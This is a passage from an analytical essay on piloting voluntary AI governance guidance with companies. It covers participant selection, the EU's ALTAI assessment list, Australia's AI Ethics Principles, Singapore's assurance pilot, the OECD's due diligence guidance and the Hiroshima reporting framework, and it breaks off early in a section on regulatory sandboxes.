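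| Large firms only | Leaves out firms without specialist staff | What happens in firms that may serve much of the market |
| Spread of sizes | Small firms need more help | Whether firms with few staff can use the guidance |
| Entry conditions | Excludes unprepared companies | How the guidance works for companies that meet the conditions |
| Lottery among applicants | Turns away willing companies | The effect on companies that apply, if there are enough of them |
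| Waiting list in random order | Delays help for some applicants | The same, but only until the second group starts |

Entry conditions need particular care because a programme that admits only leading companies can reward them but can't show how others would cope. For example, Performance Track, an EPA programme described in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014), offered publicity and modest regulatory relief to companies the agency considered environmental leaders.

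Allcott illustrates the danger with two large 1990s trials of an operation on the main artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The results were good and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients there.

Conditions on what a company will do during the pilot are usually better than conditions on what it has already achieved. The organiser could require dated test records, access for an outside checker and a follow-up visit a year later. This should discourage companies that only want the logo, though Potoski and Prakash note that stricter programmes may attract fewer members. A fee is less selective. Delmas and Keller think it would deter some free riders, but it would also keep out companies short of money, and others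 might pay for the reputation.

Choosing participants by lottery deals with selection among the applicants, because winners and losers all wanted to join. Suppose 40 companies apply for 20 places. A year later, 18 of the 20 winners test for bias before release, and so do 15 of the 20 losers. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few companies the margin of error is about 23 points either way, so the pilot may have had no effect.

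With a waiting list, every applicant gets a place, but half start, say, six months later. The order has to be random, because the companies that apply first are likely to be the keenest. Companies may accept this more readily than a lottery, but waiting can change what they do. Larkfield might put off its first bias test because help is coming, which would make the pilot look more effective than it is. Or it could get hold of the draft guidance and start early, which would make the pilot look less effective. Once the second group starts, the organiser loses the comparison it would need to see whether the effect lasts.

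Neither design provides evidence about companies that never applied. To learn about those companies, Allcott suggests choosing sites at random from the whole target population or making a special effort to recruit reluctant ones. In his data, randomly chosen sites predicted the overall average better than the sites that signed up first, even when the number of sites was fairly small.

But companies can refuse. An evaluation of American job training in the 1980s was meant to use randomly chosen sites, but only 16 of the 200 the organisers approached eventually agreed. An organiser can get round this by comparing all the invited companies, including those that refused, with companies it did not invite. The effect to detect is then much smaller. If one in ten accepts and the pilot raises uptake among them by 17 percentage points, the invited group's average rises by only 1.7 points.

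Random selection is unlikely to produce a useful measurement in a pilot with 20 places. The organiser would probably learn more by inviting companies of different sizes and starting points, and by recording who refused and why.

### Whether participants write the rules to suit themselves

Companies that test a draft help write advice for their competitors, and critics worry that they will weaken it. The Climate Challenge gives this worry some support. The early joiners helped negotiate its rules, which let each company choose its own target and leave at any time, with no penalty for missing the target. The industry's main trade association openly opposed mandatory limits.

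Participants can also have the opposite motive. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite scholars who think companies that had already invested in safety pushed for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, partly to impose costs on competitors. In hiring software, Larkfield might want fewer tests, while a rival with 30 testers might favour tests so elaborate that Larkfield couldn't afford them.

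The reply is that the people who apply guidance know where it fails, and their complaints can be true even when they are self-interested. Larkfield, for example, objected to running a full test before every weekly update.

The organiser can separate the problem a company reports from the solution it proposes. Larkfield is well placed to show how long a full test takes, but it has no special authority over how often job applicants should have that protection, so employers and groups that represent applicants should have a say. Publishing each company's comments and the changes that followed would make lobbying easier to spot, although some companies would be less frank about their failures. The organiser can also ask a few companies outside the pilot whether they have the same difficulty. If most of them already run a full test every week, the draft may not need to change.

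## Testing draft AI guidance with companies and publishing case studies

A pilot to correct the guidance and publish examples of its use has six steps after a few companies agree to take part.

1. Write a draft that is definite enough to fail. No company will report that "treat people fairly" is impossible, but it may report that it has no data for comparing error rates between men and women.
2. Recruit companies that build AI, sell it and buy it, because they will struggle with different parts of the text.
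3. Have each company apply the draft to a system in real use. Two members of staff should work through it separately and then compare answers, since a disagreement may mean that the wording is unclear.
4. Collect the passages that companies misunderstood, could not follow or skipped, and the hours they spent.
5. Revise the draft, and record which comment led to which change.
6. Publish the new text, the record of changes and the case studies.

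A small group of companies is enough to find the common faults in draft guidance. If a fault would affect a share f of all companies, and the organiser picks n companies at random, the chance that at least one of them runs into it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Companies testing the draft | Chance of finding a fault that troubles 1 in 5 | Chance of finding a fault that troubles 1 in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
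| 6 | 74% | 26% |
| 17 | 98% | 58% |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% |

The rows match the six organisations in Australia's pilot, the 17 companies that submitted AI applications for testing in Singapore's, and the roughly fifty interviews in the EU's. None of these groups was a random sample, though, and a larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out a whole type of company. For example, fifty developers may never notice that a question makes no sense to a company that bought its AI from someone else.

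### The EU's assessment list

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. The guidelines came with a draft assessment list, which turned each requirement into questions a company could answer about its own system.

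The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes three ways of giving feedback: an online questionnaire for anyone who registered, in-depth interviews with selected organisations, and an online forum for sharing good practice. More than 350 stakeholders took part. *Is your AI trustworthy?*, published by the law firm Reed Smith a few days before the pilot closed, put registrations at over 450, so perhaps a fifth of those who registered gave no feedback. "Stakeholders" can also include groups other than companies, so the total doesn't show how many businesses tried the list on a real system.

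Participants criticised the draft's feasibility, coverage, organisation and relationship to existing rules. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, says the feedback led to a shorter list with fewer duplicate questions, fewer vague adjectives and more consistent wording. Users could now skip questions that their earlier answers had made irrelevant. The new version also separated legal obligations from recommendations, which matters to a company deciding what it can leave out. The group's revised list, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), came out on 17 July 2020 as a document and a web tool.

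The pilot therefore improved the text, but there is much less evidence that companies went on to use it. The web tool gives an organisation scores and recommendations. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, these are solely for finding areas to improve, so using the tool creates no public record. There seems to be no published count of users, and the tool is still labelled a "prototype".

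Some individual uses of ALTAI have been published. Adra's *Application of the ALTAI tool to power grids, railway network* contains answers from operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control. Stahl and Leach (2022), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, tried the list on research that applies computing to brain data. A review, *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), recommended ways to promote wider adoption in industry, which suggests that the list was not yet common there.

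*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) reports the most detailed later test, which applied the list to software that recommends products on a Norwegian marketplace for second-hand goods. The three researchers each assessed the software separately, and two senior employees of the company produced a fourth assessment together. The assessors all used the same tool and had agreed which part of the service to assess. One researcher's answers gave the software zero for transparency, the other two researchers' answers each gave it about 3, and the company's gave it about 4.

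The company had bought the software ready-made and could not answer several questions about how it worked. The assessment tool had no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. Its recommendations included a "stop button" for aborting an operation, which makes sense for an autonomous machine but is hard to interpret for an online shop. The company called the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating the software because the questions seemed to be for firms that develop their own algorithms. The researchers still found the tool's list of questions helpful for structuring a discussion.

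This is one product at one company, and Tokas and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of missing information, ambiguous questions and differing values. But the problem with AI bought from outside vendors is probably widespread, since about two thirds of the Australian organisations in Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey used such systems. Either the 2019 pilot failed to reveal the difficulty or buying AI has become more common since. Either way, the remedy is to test the guidance again rather than rely on a single pilot before release.

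### Australia's AI Ethics Principles

Australia did most of its consulting before the pilot. A discussion paper in April 2019 drew 130 written responses, according to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*. Respondents wanted practical guidance on applying AI ethics principles. Later that year, five companies agreed to test the resulting eight principles: National Australia Bank (NAB), Commonwealth Bank, the telecoms company Telstra, Microsoft, and Flamingo AI, which made AI assistants. A sixth organisation joined later.

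The Minister for Industry, Science and Technology's *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* presented the principles as already agreed. After the pilot, Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021) listed the same eight headings in the same order, with only "social" changed to "societal". By Jowell's standard, a pilot has to take place while the policy can still change, so this was hardly a pilot. It mainly produced case studies and a set of general lessons, which the government published in 2021.

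NAB tested facial recognition that lets customers prove their identity with a smartphone. The software, from OCR Labs, compares a photo of an identity document with images of the customer. NAB configured it to send any request it couldn't verify to staff instead of rejecting it. iTnews' *NAB pilots facial recognition for identity verification* reports that the bank also merged some of its ethics processes, raised awareness among staff, and created ways to monitor the system and to get advice on ethical risks.

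The case study calls this "a fairly low-risk use of AI". That may be right, but facial recognition has often worked less well for some groups than for others, and the human check only helps people the software fails to match. It doesn't catch impostors the software accepts. An outside reader would want the rates of both errors for each group.

Commonwealth Bank examined Bill Sense, a feature of its app that helps customers plan for regular payments up to a year ahead. In its announcement, Commonwealth Bank (2021) credits its "well-established processes and governance" with helping it to apply AI safely, and describes joining the pilot as "an easy decision". It sounds as though the bank was already doing most of the work involved. Its experience shows that the principles are compatible with a large bank's existing procedures, but it's weak evidence that the principles changed those procedures.

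Telstra offers the best evidence of changed practice. iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use* describes how the pilot helped the company set minimum standards for AI suppliers. Telstra now asks suppliers which data they trained a system on and whether they regularly check it for bias. It also used the pilot to identify one person accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell an outside system. A body drawn from several departments must approve any AI that informs decisions that significantly affect people.

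The next step would be to find out whether these procedures ever led Telstra to turn down a supplier or change a system. Telstra admitted that sharing accountability with suppliers "is not a simple exercise".

Microsoft set up an internal governance structure to standardise its requirements, practices and staff training for responsible AI. Microsoft and Flamingo AI took part in the pilot as sellers, unlike Telstra, which was a buyer. Developers in the pilot found it hard to manage ethical problems after a sale, when they no longer controlled how the customer used the system. Buyers recognised that they could not outsource their responsibility but depended on vendors for information about the system's training data and limitations. Participants also found fairness harder to judge and measure than some of the other principles.

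### Practice across Australia after the pilot

The think tank CEDA held workshops with its member organisations in late 2021 and early 2022, months after the case studies appeared. It concluded that members faced broadly the same problems as those in the government's pilot. They struggled to assess suppliers and to agree on what fairness meant in everyday decisions. Only 8% described their organisation's adoption of AI as mature. CEDA noted that participants were probably more engaged with the subject than most, so the average organisation may have been further behind. However, a few months was too little time for the pilot's lessons to spread far.

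National surveys cover a longer period.

| Year | Organisations | Share in the top category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 416 | 8% |
| 2024 | 413 | 8% |
| 2025 | 418 | 12% |

The 2021 figure comes from Computer Weekly's *Australian organisations lack maturity in responsible AI*, and Telstra was one of the survey's two sponsors. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) reports that the average organisation had adopted 12 of the 38 listed practices by 2024. The list had grown to 45 practices by 2025, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

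The organisations using AI changed too. Of those already using it in 2025, 79% had done so for less than four years, so most had no AI to govern during the pilot. These newer users averaged 42 out of 100, against 54 for more experienced users. An influx of beginners can hold the national average down even if every organisation is improving. Organisers also can't rely on publicity at the launch, because many of the companies they need to reach will only start looking for guidance years later.

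Reported uptake of the principles is high. In 2025, 46% of respondents told Fifth Quadrant that their organisation had Australia's AI Ethics Principles in place, and 11% named the EU's ethics guidelines. But respondents seem to have used "in place" loosely, since a third gave the same answer about the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which was then only about seven months old.

Fewer respondents reported carrying out specific practices. About 80% agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge their AI systems, one of the eight principles, but only 36% had developed a formal process for challenging decisions made with AI. The pilot had drawn attention to the problem of relying on vendors, yet only 21% had assessed a vendor's performance claims when planning to use a system whose workings they couldn't fully see. This was the least common of the 45 practices.

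Fairness also remained difficult. Among the nearly 250 organisations that later assessed themselves online, it scored lowest of the five areas Fifth Quadrant measures, at 7 out of 20. Only 32% had reviewed their training data and algorithms for bias.

*Beware the gap* (2024), a review of 23 licensed firms by ASIC, Australia's financial services regulator, found a similar pattern without relying on an anonymous survey. The Adviser reported that only 12 of the firms had AI policies that mentioned fairness or related ideas such as accessibility. Some of the firms with weaker arrangements had no ethics principles for AI and no committee to oversee it, according to Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC report on AI governance*. Two of the country's largest banks had joined the pilot five years earlier, and their example might have been expected to influence other financial firms.

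The figures show that a handful of well-known companies was not enough to make these practices normal within about five years. The pilot may still have had some effect outside the participants. The first survey came two years after the principles, there was no comparison industry, and practice might have been worse without the principles.

The clearest lasting influence is on government itself. The Data and Digital Ministers' *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024) builds on the 2019 principles. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) then piloted an impact assessment for public servants, this time testing a draft. DTA (2025) explains that users had to document how their project fitted the principles. DTA's *Context, data and rationale* lists what officials must explain, starting with how they will define and measure fairness, which had also troubled the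 companies. But the principles could have reached these documents without any company trying them out, so the influence comes more from the principles than from the company pilot.

### Singapore and the Council of Europe

Singapore reversed the usual order by testing AI systems to gather material for guidance before drafting it. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the pilot paired organisations already using generative AI with firms that specialise in testing it. IMDA reports that 16 testers and 17 deployers took part.

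The results came out on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports more than 100 participants from over 33 companies in ten industries, with 17 case studies. There were as many case studies as deployers, which suggests that the organisers did not publish only the successes. Involving a specialist tester also makes the cases less dependent on a company's view of its own product, although testers have a commercial interest in showing that testing is worthwhile.

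One lesson was that it's hard to narrow a long list of possible risks down to the ones that matter for a particular use. TechNode Global reports that the recommended solution was to involve subject experts throughout the application's life. A hospital's chatbot, for example, would need clinicians to say which wrong answers are dangerous.

The aims of the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* included informing future testing standards and laying the foundations of a market for outside testing. Both have led to further work. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes an open-ended successor that has paired deployers with testers since 7 July 2025. In 2026 the Foundation also presented a scheme to recognise competent testers, in which firms including PwC and Resaro had shown interest. So far this mostly shows that firms are willing to sell tests. The number of companies that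 buy tests without a public body arranging the match would be a better measure of how far the practice has spread.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It starts with an analysis of the risks in the system's context, followed by an impact assessment. Other organisers can learn little from HUDERIA's trials because no participant numbers or results appear to be public.

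### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The OECD released its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI at a summit in India in February 2026. It addresses three groups: suppliers of inputs such as data, hardware and finance; companies that develop or deploy AI systems; and companies that use them. For each of its six steps, the guidance lists matching provisions in other frameworks, so a company that already follows one of them can see what it has covered.

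Each step also includes "practical examples for implementation". Most are suggested actions, not accounts of what a company did. For example, a company could fill out a short questionnaire about every new AI system and investigate further only if the answers point to high risk, or set thresholds for how severe or likely a risk must be to trigger a deeper review. The OECD drew the examples from existing frameworks, desk research and consultations with experts, and warns that not every example will suit every situation. A company can get ideas from these examples, but can't learn from them how long the questionnaire takes or how many systems it flags.

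OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, called the guidance useful but criticised it for lacking detailed examples of the harm AI can do. OECD Watch expects the OECD to publish online models that apply the guidance to particular risks and users. The OECD also planned to launch an online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance. The launch was due between 29 June and 3 July 2026, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it happened on time.

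No pilot of the guidance appears to be under way, and the OECD has not announced any measure of uptake. This is a missed opportunity, particularly since the OECD tested the Hiroshima reporting framework with companies. The online models could still serve as a pilot if the OECD wrote them with companies that had worked through all six steps, and corrected the guidance where those companies got stuck.

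The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) provides a rough baseline. It covers what companies in 11 sectors disclose about their use of AI, and its organisers intend to repeat the survey. According to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, 72% of the companies did not report carrying out any impact assessment for AI. A faster fall in that share in sectors where the OECD promoted its guidance than in others would be some evidence of an effect. But the figure measures disclosure, so it could also fall because companies began to publish assessments they were already doing.

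### The limits of case studies

A case study is good evidence that something is possible. Telstra's account, for example, shows that a large company can question its AI suppliers about bias. A case study can also report what the work cost and reveal unclear wording, as the four conflicting assessments of the Norwegian software did.

Case studies can't show how common a practice is. The Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025) combines a survey of 344 people with case studies of five "carefully selected AI leaders". Choosing leaders makes sense for teaching others, but only the survey could provide evidence about the typical organisation. Even if 17 companies picked at random all managed to follow some guidance, up to about 16% of companies in general might still be unable to, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit doesn't apply when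 the companies are volunteers, because they aren't a random sample.

A case study on its own also cannot establish cause. Telstra might have written its supplier standards without the pilot, since participants in the Australian pilot all expected growing pressure from the public and regulators. Dated documents would help show whether the pilot had an effect. For example, if the first draft of the standards quotes the principles, the pilot probably contributed to them.

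Failures also tend to go unreported when companies write their own case studies, because a company has little reason to publish an account that might embarrass it or help someone sue it. Suppose 20 companies try a piece of guidance, and 12 succeed and eight fail. Ten of the successful companies agree to publish a case study, but only two of the others do. Even if every case study is accurate, readers will see a success rate of 83% (ten of 12) instead of the true 60%.

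Companies can speak more frankly when they're anonymous. The Norwegian company that found the EU list "very little useful" was anonymous, and it's hard to imagine a bank putting its name to those words in a government publication. But a case study is a less powerful example when the company isn't named. An organiser can publish both named accounts of what worked and a joint list of difficulties that doesn't identify anyone. The Australian government did roughly this with its general lessons, which were more candid about problems than Commonwealth Bank's announcement.

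A useful case study reports:

- which version of the guidance the company used, on which system, and who chose that system
- what the company already did before the pilot, with dates
- how many hours the work took, which staff did it, and what outside help they had
- which recommendations the company misunderstood, skipped or could not follow
- which decisions changed as a result, including any release it delayed or supplier it rejected
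- who wrote the account, who approved it, and what kinds of information they left out
- whether the company was still using the practice a year later

The organiser should also state how many participants produced no case study, and why. If two of six companies published nothing, readers need to know that before they draw lessons from the other four.

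## Asking AI companies to report publicly under the Hiroshima framework

Under the Hiroshima framework, every participating organisation answers the same questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers in full, which makes them easier to compare than case studies, where each company decides what to write about. The OECD has piloted the questionnaire, used it, revised it, piloted it again and reissued it, and anyone can look up who has answered. Few other schemes offer as good a chance to see whether a pilot reached organisations beyond those that volunteered for it.

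### From a code to a questionnaire

The framework grew out of a May 2023 summit in Hiroshima of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. That October, G7 leaders agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the civil society group CAIDP, lists the code's 11 actions, which include identifying risks, watching for weaknesses after release, securing systems, marking AI-generated content and reporting publicly.

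In March 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations were applying the code, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, name 17 organisations that helped to shape it, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process.)

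The pilot ran from July to early September 2024. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including developers, start-ups, research institutions and specialist AI auditing firms. The G7 then planned to shorten the text, check it against other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, and build an online form. The final version opened on 7 February 2025.

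This was a pilot even by Jowell's standard, since the text was still open to change. But it seems to have left some large faults in the questionnaire. People who wrote the first public reports told Ema and colleagues that the questionnaire was too long and repetitive, that the intent of some questions was unclear, and that they didn't know whether to describe a particular model or the whole company's policy. Either the OECD did not fully act on the pilot's feedback, or these problems only became serious once companies had to publish their answers.

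The second version addresses several of these complaints. The OECD piloted it with organisations from seven countries and released it on 28 May 2026. It distinguishes between companies that develop models, companies that build applications and companies that use AI, so that each can concentrate on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* shows that participants in the first round had already asked for simpler formats and separate modules for different roles. Companies' experience therefore improved the questionnaire, but the first public round probably contributed at least as much as the original pilot.

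### What the questionnaire asks and what nobody checks

The first version had 39 questions in seven areas. They covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about those systems, who oversees AI and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and how its AI benefits society. An organisation could answer "not applicable" or describe plans instead of current practices.

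The OECD checks three things, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*: that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. It doesn't check whether the answers are true. Organisations have to attest that they are, and the OECD may remove one whose answers turn out to be false, but it would probably have to learn that from somebody else.

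*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a paper for two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviews the first 24 reports. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned or was still trying out. Reports described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something without asking for details. The framework is meant for advanced AI, but one participant, the Canadian company TELUS Digital, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

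The reports also varied in length, from 9 pages to 60. Microsoft wrote the longest, while Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages. Some leading developers mostly linked to documents they had already published. If a company later edits a linked page, readers can no longer use the report to find out what the company was doing in 2025.

On the steps of uptake, then, a Hiroshima report is reliable evidence only that a company has published a document.

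The tick-boxes in version 2.0 make the answers easier to count, but no easier to verify. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examines 31 reports for information about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of these organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, rather than just the model. Companies can use these figures to compare themselves with others, but the figures don't show that the framework caused any of the practices.

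### Why companies took part and what it cost them

Ema and colleagues interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025. Seven were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. In most cases they spoke for 30 to 45 minutes with the people who had written the report, and promised them anonymity. All 11 were large companies, so the interviews can't be used to judge how burdensome reporting is for a small one.

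The companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted to impress international bodies, or to show governments that they were ready for regulation and perhaps influence it. Others wrote for business customers deciding what to buy, or for the general public. Many also valued reporting as an exercise for their own staff.

At an event in Tokyo in November 2025, a representative of NEC, a Japanese technology company, said it had joined the 2024 pilot because it expected the framework to match future Japanese policy and wanted industry's views included from the design stage, according to *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026). Salesforce's chief ethics officer has since made a similar case in OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, complaining that countries' differing rules create "compliance headaches". If companies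 report mainly to influence or simplify regulation, they have good reason to report carefully but less reason to change their practices.

The interview findings don't include the hours or money companies spent on reporting. Some companies mostly rearranged information that was already public, while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. They also had to report in English, which an adviser to the Japanese government called a considerable burden. Ema's group has since produced a guide in Japanese and English, the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), which advises companies to describe their current situation honestly rather than aim for perfect compliance.

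That advice is hard to reconcile with using the reports to reward good practice. When Ema and colleagues showed companies and officials a sample ranking of reports, some objected strongly. They had a point, because a ranking would punish a company for admitting a weakness that its competitors had left out. But without a ranking, a company with excellent safety practices gets much the same credit as one that has merely filled in the form. Potoski and Prakash's account of voluntary programmes depends on outsiders learning something about members from the programme's name, but here they learn only that the company answered the questions.

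### Whether reporting changed anything inside the companies

The OECD published its analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. Its summary says that larger technology firms evaluated risk in more advanced ways, and that companies had made only limited use of technical tools for marking AI-generated content. These findings describe practice at one point in time. The OECD nonetheless concludes in the summary that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception", which is a broad conclusion to draw from 20 voluntary reports.

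The best-supported internal effect is better coordination. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said the same. This is a real and quite likely benefit, since departments have to talk to each other to complete a questionnaire that covers both security and social impact. But it is a smaller change than adding a safety test or delaying a release.

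The representative of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese AI company, gave a more specific example at the Tokyo event. He had been solely responsible for the company's AI governance since 2020. Some of the questions made him notice "aspects he had previously overlooked", and he reorganised the company's practices around the OECD's principles. He didn't name a product or decision that changed as a result. Still, a company where one person handles all AI governance probably has more to learn from the 39 questions than Microsoft does.

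Much of what the reports describe was clearly in place before the companies wrote them. At the same event Ema described what amounts to a selection effect, in which companies considering a report had already assessed their use of AI, set out a vision and decided who was responsible, and were now working out how to tell people about it. Ema knows the participants well but is not a detached observer, having helped to write the handbook and invited ABEJA to take part.

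Legal duties are another source of existing practices. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD article based on that work, reports that 80% of the questions refer to matters the EU rules cover, although the match is often loose. Companies can therefore reuse evidence prepared for the EU. This makes reporting less work, which should attract more companies, but it also means that more of the reported practices would exist without the framework.

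Bogen and colleagues surveyed organisations that had submitted reports and asked whether reporting had helped to prompt changes in their internal policies. Respondents could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", but the published findings do not include a count of the answers. The OECD could easily add the question to the reporting form and ask for the date and a description of each change.

### Who has reported

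The OECD's public list held 60 reports from 44 organisations at the end of November 2026. Of these, 25 reports belong to the first round and 35 to version 2.0.

| Country | First-round reporters | Of these, reported again | New under version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| United States | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
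| France | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 19 |

Most participants in the first round were large organisations. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues classified, 18 had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten. Participants included model developers, telecoms operators, IT firms, consultancies and a Korean preparatory school. Consultancies have a particular reason to take part because a report can advertise their services. One, Data Privacy and AI, used its report to outline the advice it gives clients.

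A report should count as spread only if it comes from an organisation that the organisers had not already signed up. Thirteen companies pledged to report when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All of them did, although Amazon took until October 2025. The other 12 first-round reporters had not pledged, but some may have been in the pilot. The G7's account of the pilot names only the participants' countries. Three of the 12 came from countries with no pilot participants: Infosys, a large Indian IT company; MGOIT, a tiny Romanian firm; and the Korean school. Infosys also belongs to a group of organisations that support the Hiroshima process, so only MGOIT and the school reported without any visible earlier tie. There may well have been more, but outsiders can't tell unless the OECD publishes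 the names of the organisations that took part in the pilot.

Ten of the 19 newcomers under version 2.0 had pledged at the launch. The other nine are more likely to be cases of reporting spreading beyond the early adopters, though some may have joined the second pilot. None of the nine is a major AI developer.

Pledges have also become a less reliable sign that a company will report. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete a version 2.0 report, but six months later 35 of them, including Amazon, SoftBank, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando, had not published one. They may still be working on their reports, since the OECD has moved the cut-off for its next full analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. Until then, the only published findings from the new reports are short articles such as *Inside AI risk management* and the one on agents.

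The nationalities of the reporting organisations suggest that governments did much of the recruiting. Nine of the first 25 were from Japan, which started the process, and none were from France. France then held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0 in Paris, and ten of the 19 newcomers were French. If companies were mainly copying their competitors, more than two new American organisations should have followed Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

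Several important developers are missing. Meta and Mistral AI both helped to shape the original questionnaire, and Mistral later pledged as well, but neither has ever reported. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the list. Eligible organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This appears to rule China out.

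### Whether participation has stalled

In early 2026, participation seemed to have stalled. The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, and the total rose to only 25 by the end of that year. It was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP, even though 66 countries and regions had by then joined the group of governments that supports the process. Nine of the first 25 organisations have not reported again, although the OECD asks for an update every year.

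Version 2.0 then brought in 31 reports by the end of September, so it is no longer quite right to say that reporting has stalled. But only four more had appeared by the end of November, all from newcomers. The number seems to jump when the OECD and a host government campaign for reports and to rise slowly otherwise, as one would expect if organisations report because they are recruited. If the practice were spreading by itself, reports should keep arriving between campaigns. The total is also very small compared with the number of organisations that could report, now that the framework is open to companies that only use AI. Even if just 10,000 were eligible, 44 would be less than half a per cent of them.

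A defender of the framework can reply that the number of organisations reporting is the wrong measure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each reported twice, and what they do affects far more people than the practices of several hundred small firms. The original code was for developers of advanced AI, a much smaller industry, and these three companies make up a large share of it. Their reports are more useful than another 40 from consultancies to a reader who wants to know how leading developers describe their precautions.

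This is a good argument about coverage, but it doesn't establish that the framework changed anything. The leading developers already published a great deal about safety, and some of them answered the questionnaire by linking to it. Their participation matters only if the reports change their own conduct or help customers and regulators put pressure on them. Customers could do this by choosing suppliers based on their reports. But Bogen and colleagues have found that companies that use AI are still largely unfamiliar with the framework. About half of their 110 survey respondents knew of it but not in detail, and since the survey went out through LinkedIn and specialist mailing lists, awareness among companies in general is probably lower.

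The 16 organisations that have reported twice offer the best chance of finding an effect. An investigator could pick a practice that both versions cover, such as external testing before release, and ask each organisation for dated records showing whether it began before the framework opened in February 2025. Whatever Meta and xAI have published elsewhere could provide a rough comparison, though laws requiring published safety frameworks may now be changing practice in both groups.

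## Running a regulatory sandbox for AI products

A Hiroshima report contains only what a company chooses to write about itself. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator sees the product being tested, so it can learn things that would never appear in a public report. But much of what it learns is confidential, which makes it hard for other companies to benefit.

A sandbox tests a product rather than guidance, so the regulator learns how its existing rules apply to that product. If Larkfield brought in its ranking software, the regulator might decide that a recruiter who approves 300 rankings with one click is not really overseeing the software. Larkfield could then fix the problem, but its competitors wouldn't hear about it unless somebody wrote it down. The exit report can record what happened in one company's test, and the regulator can publish lessons for everyone.

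### From application to published lessons

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* breaks an EU sandbox down into 29 activities. They fit into seven broader steps, which other schemes mostly share.

1. The company applies. It describes its product, the people the product could harm, its existing safeguards and the question about the rules that it wants to settle.
2. The regulator checks which applicants are eligible and chooses among them.
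3. The two agree a test plan, which sets out the question, the data, the measurements and the end date.
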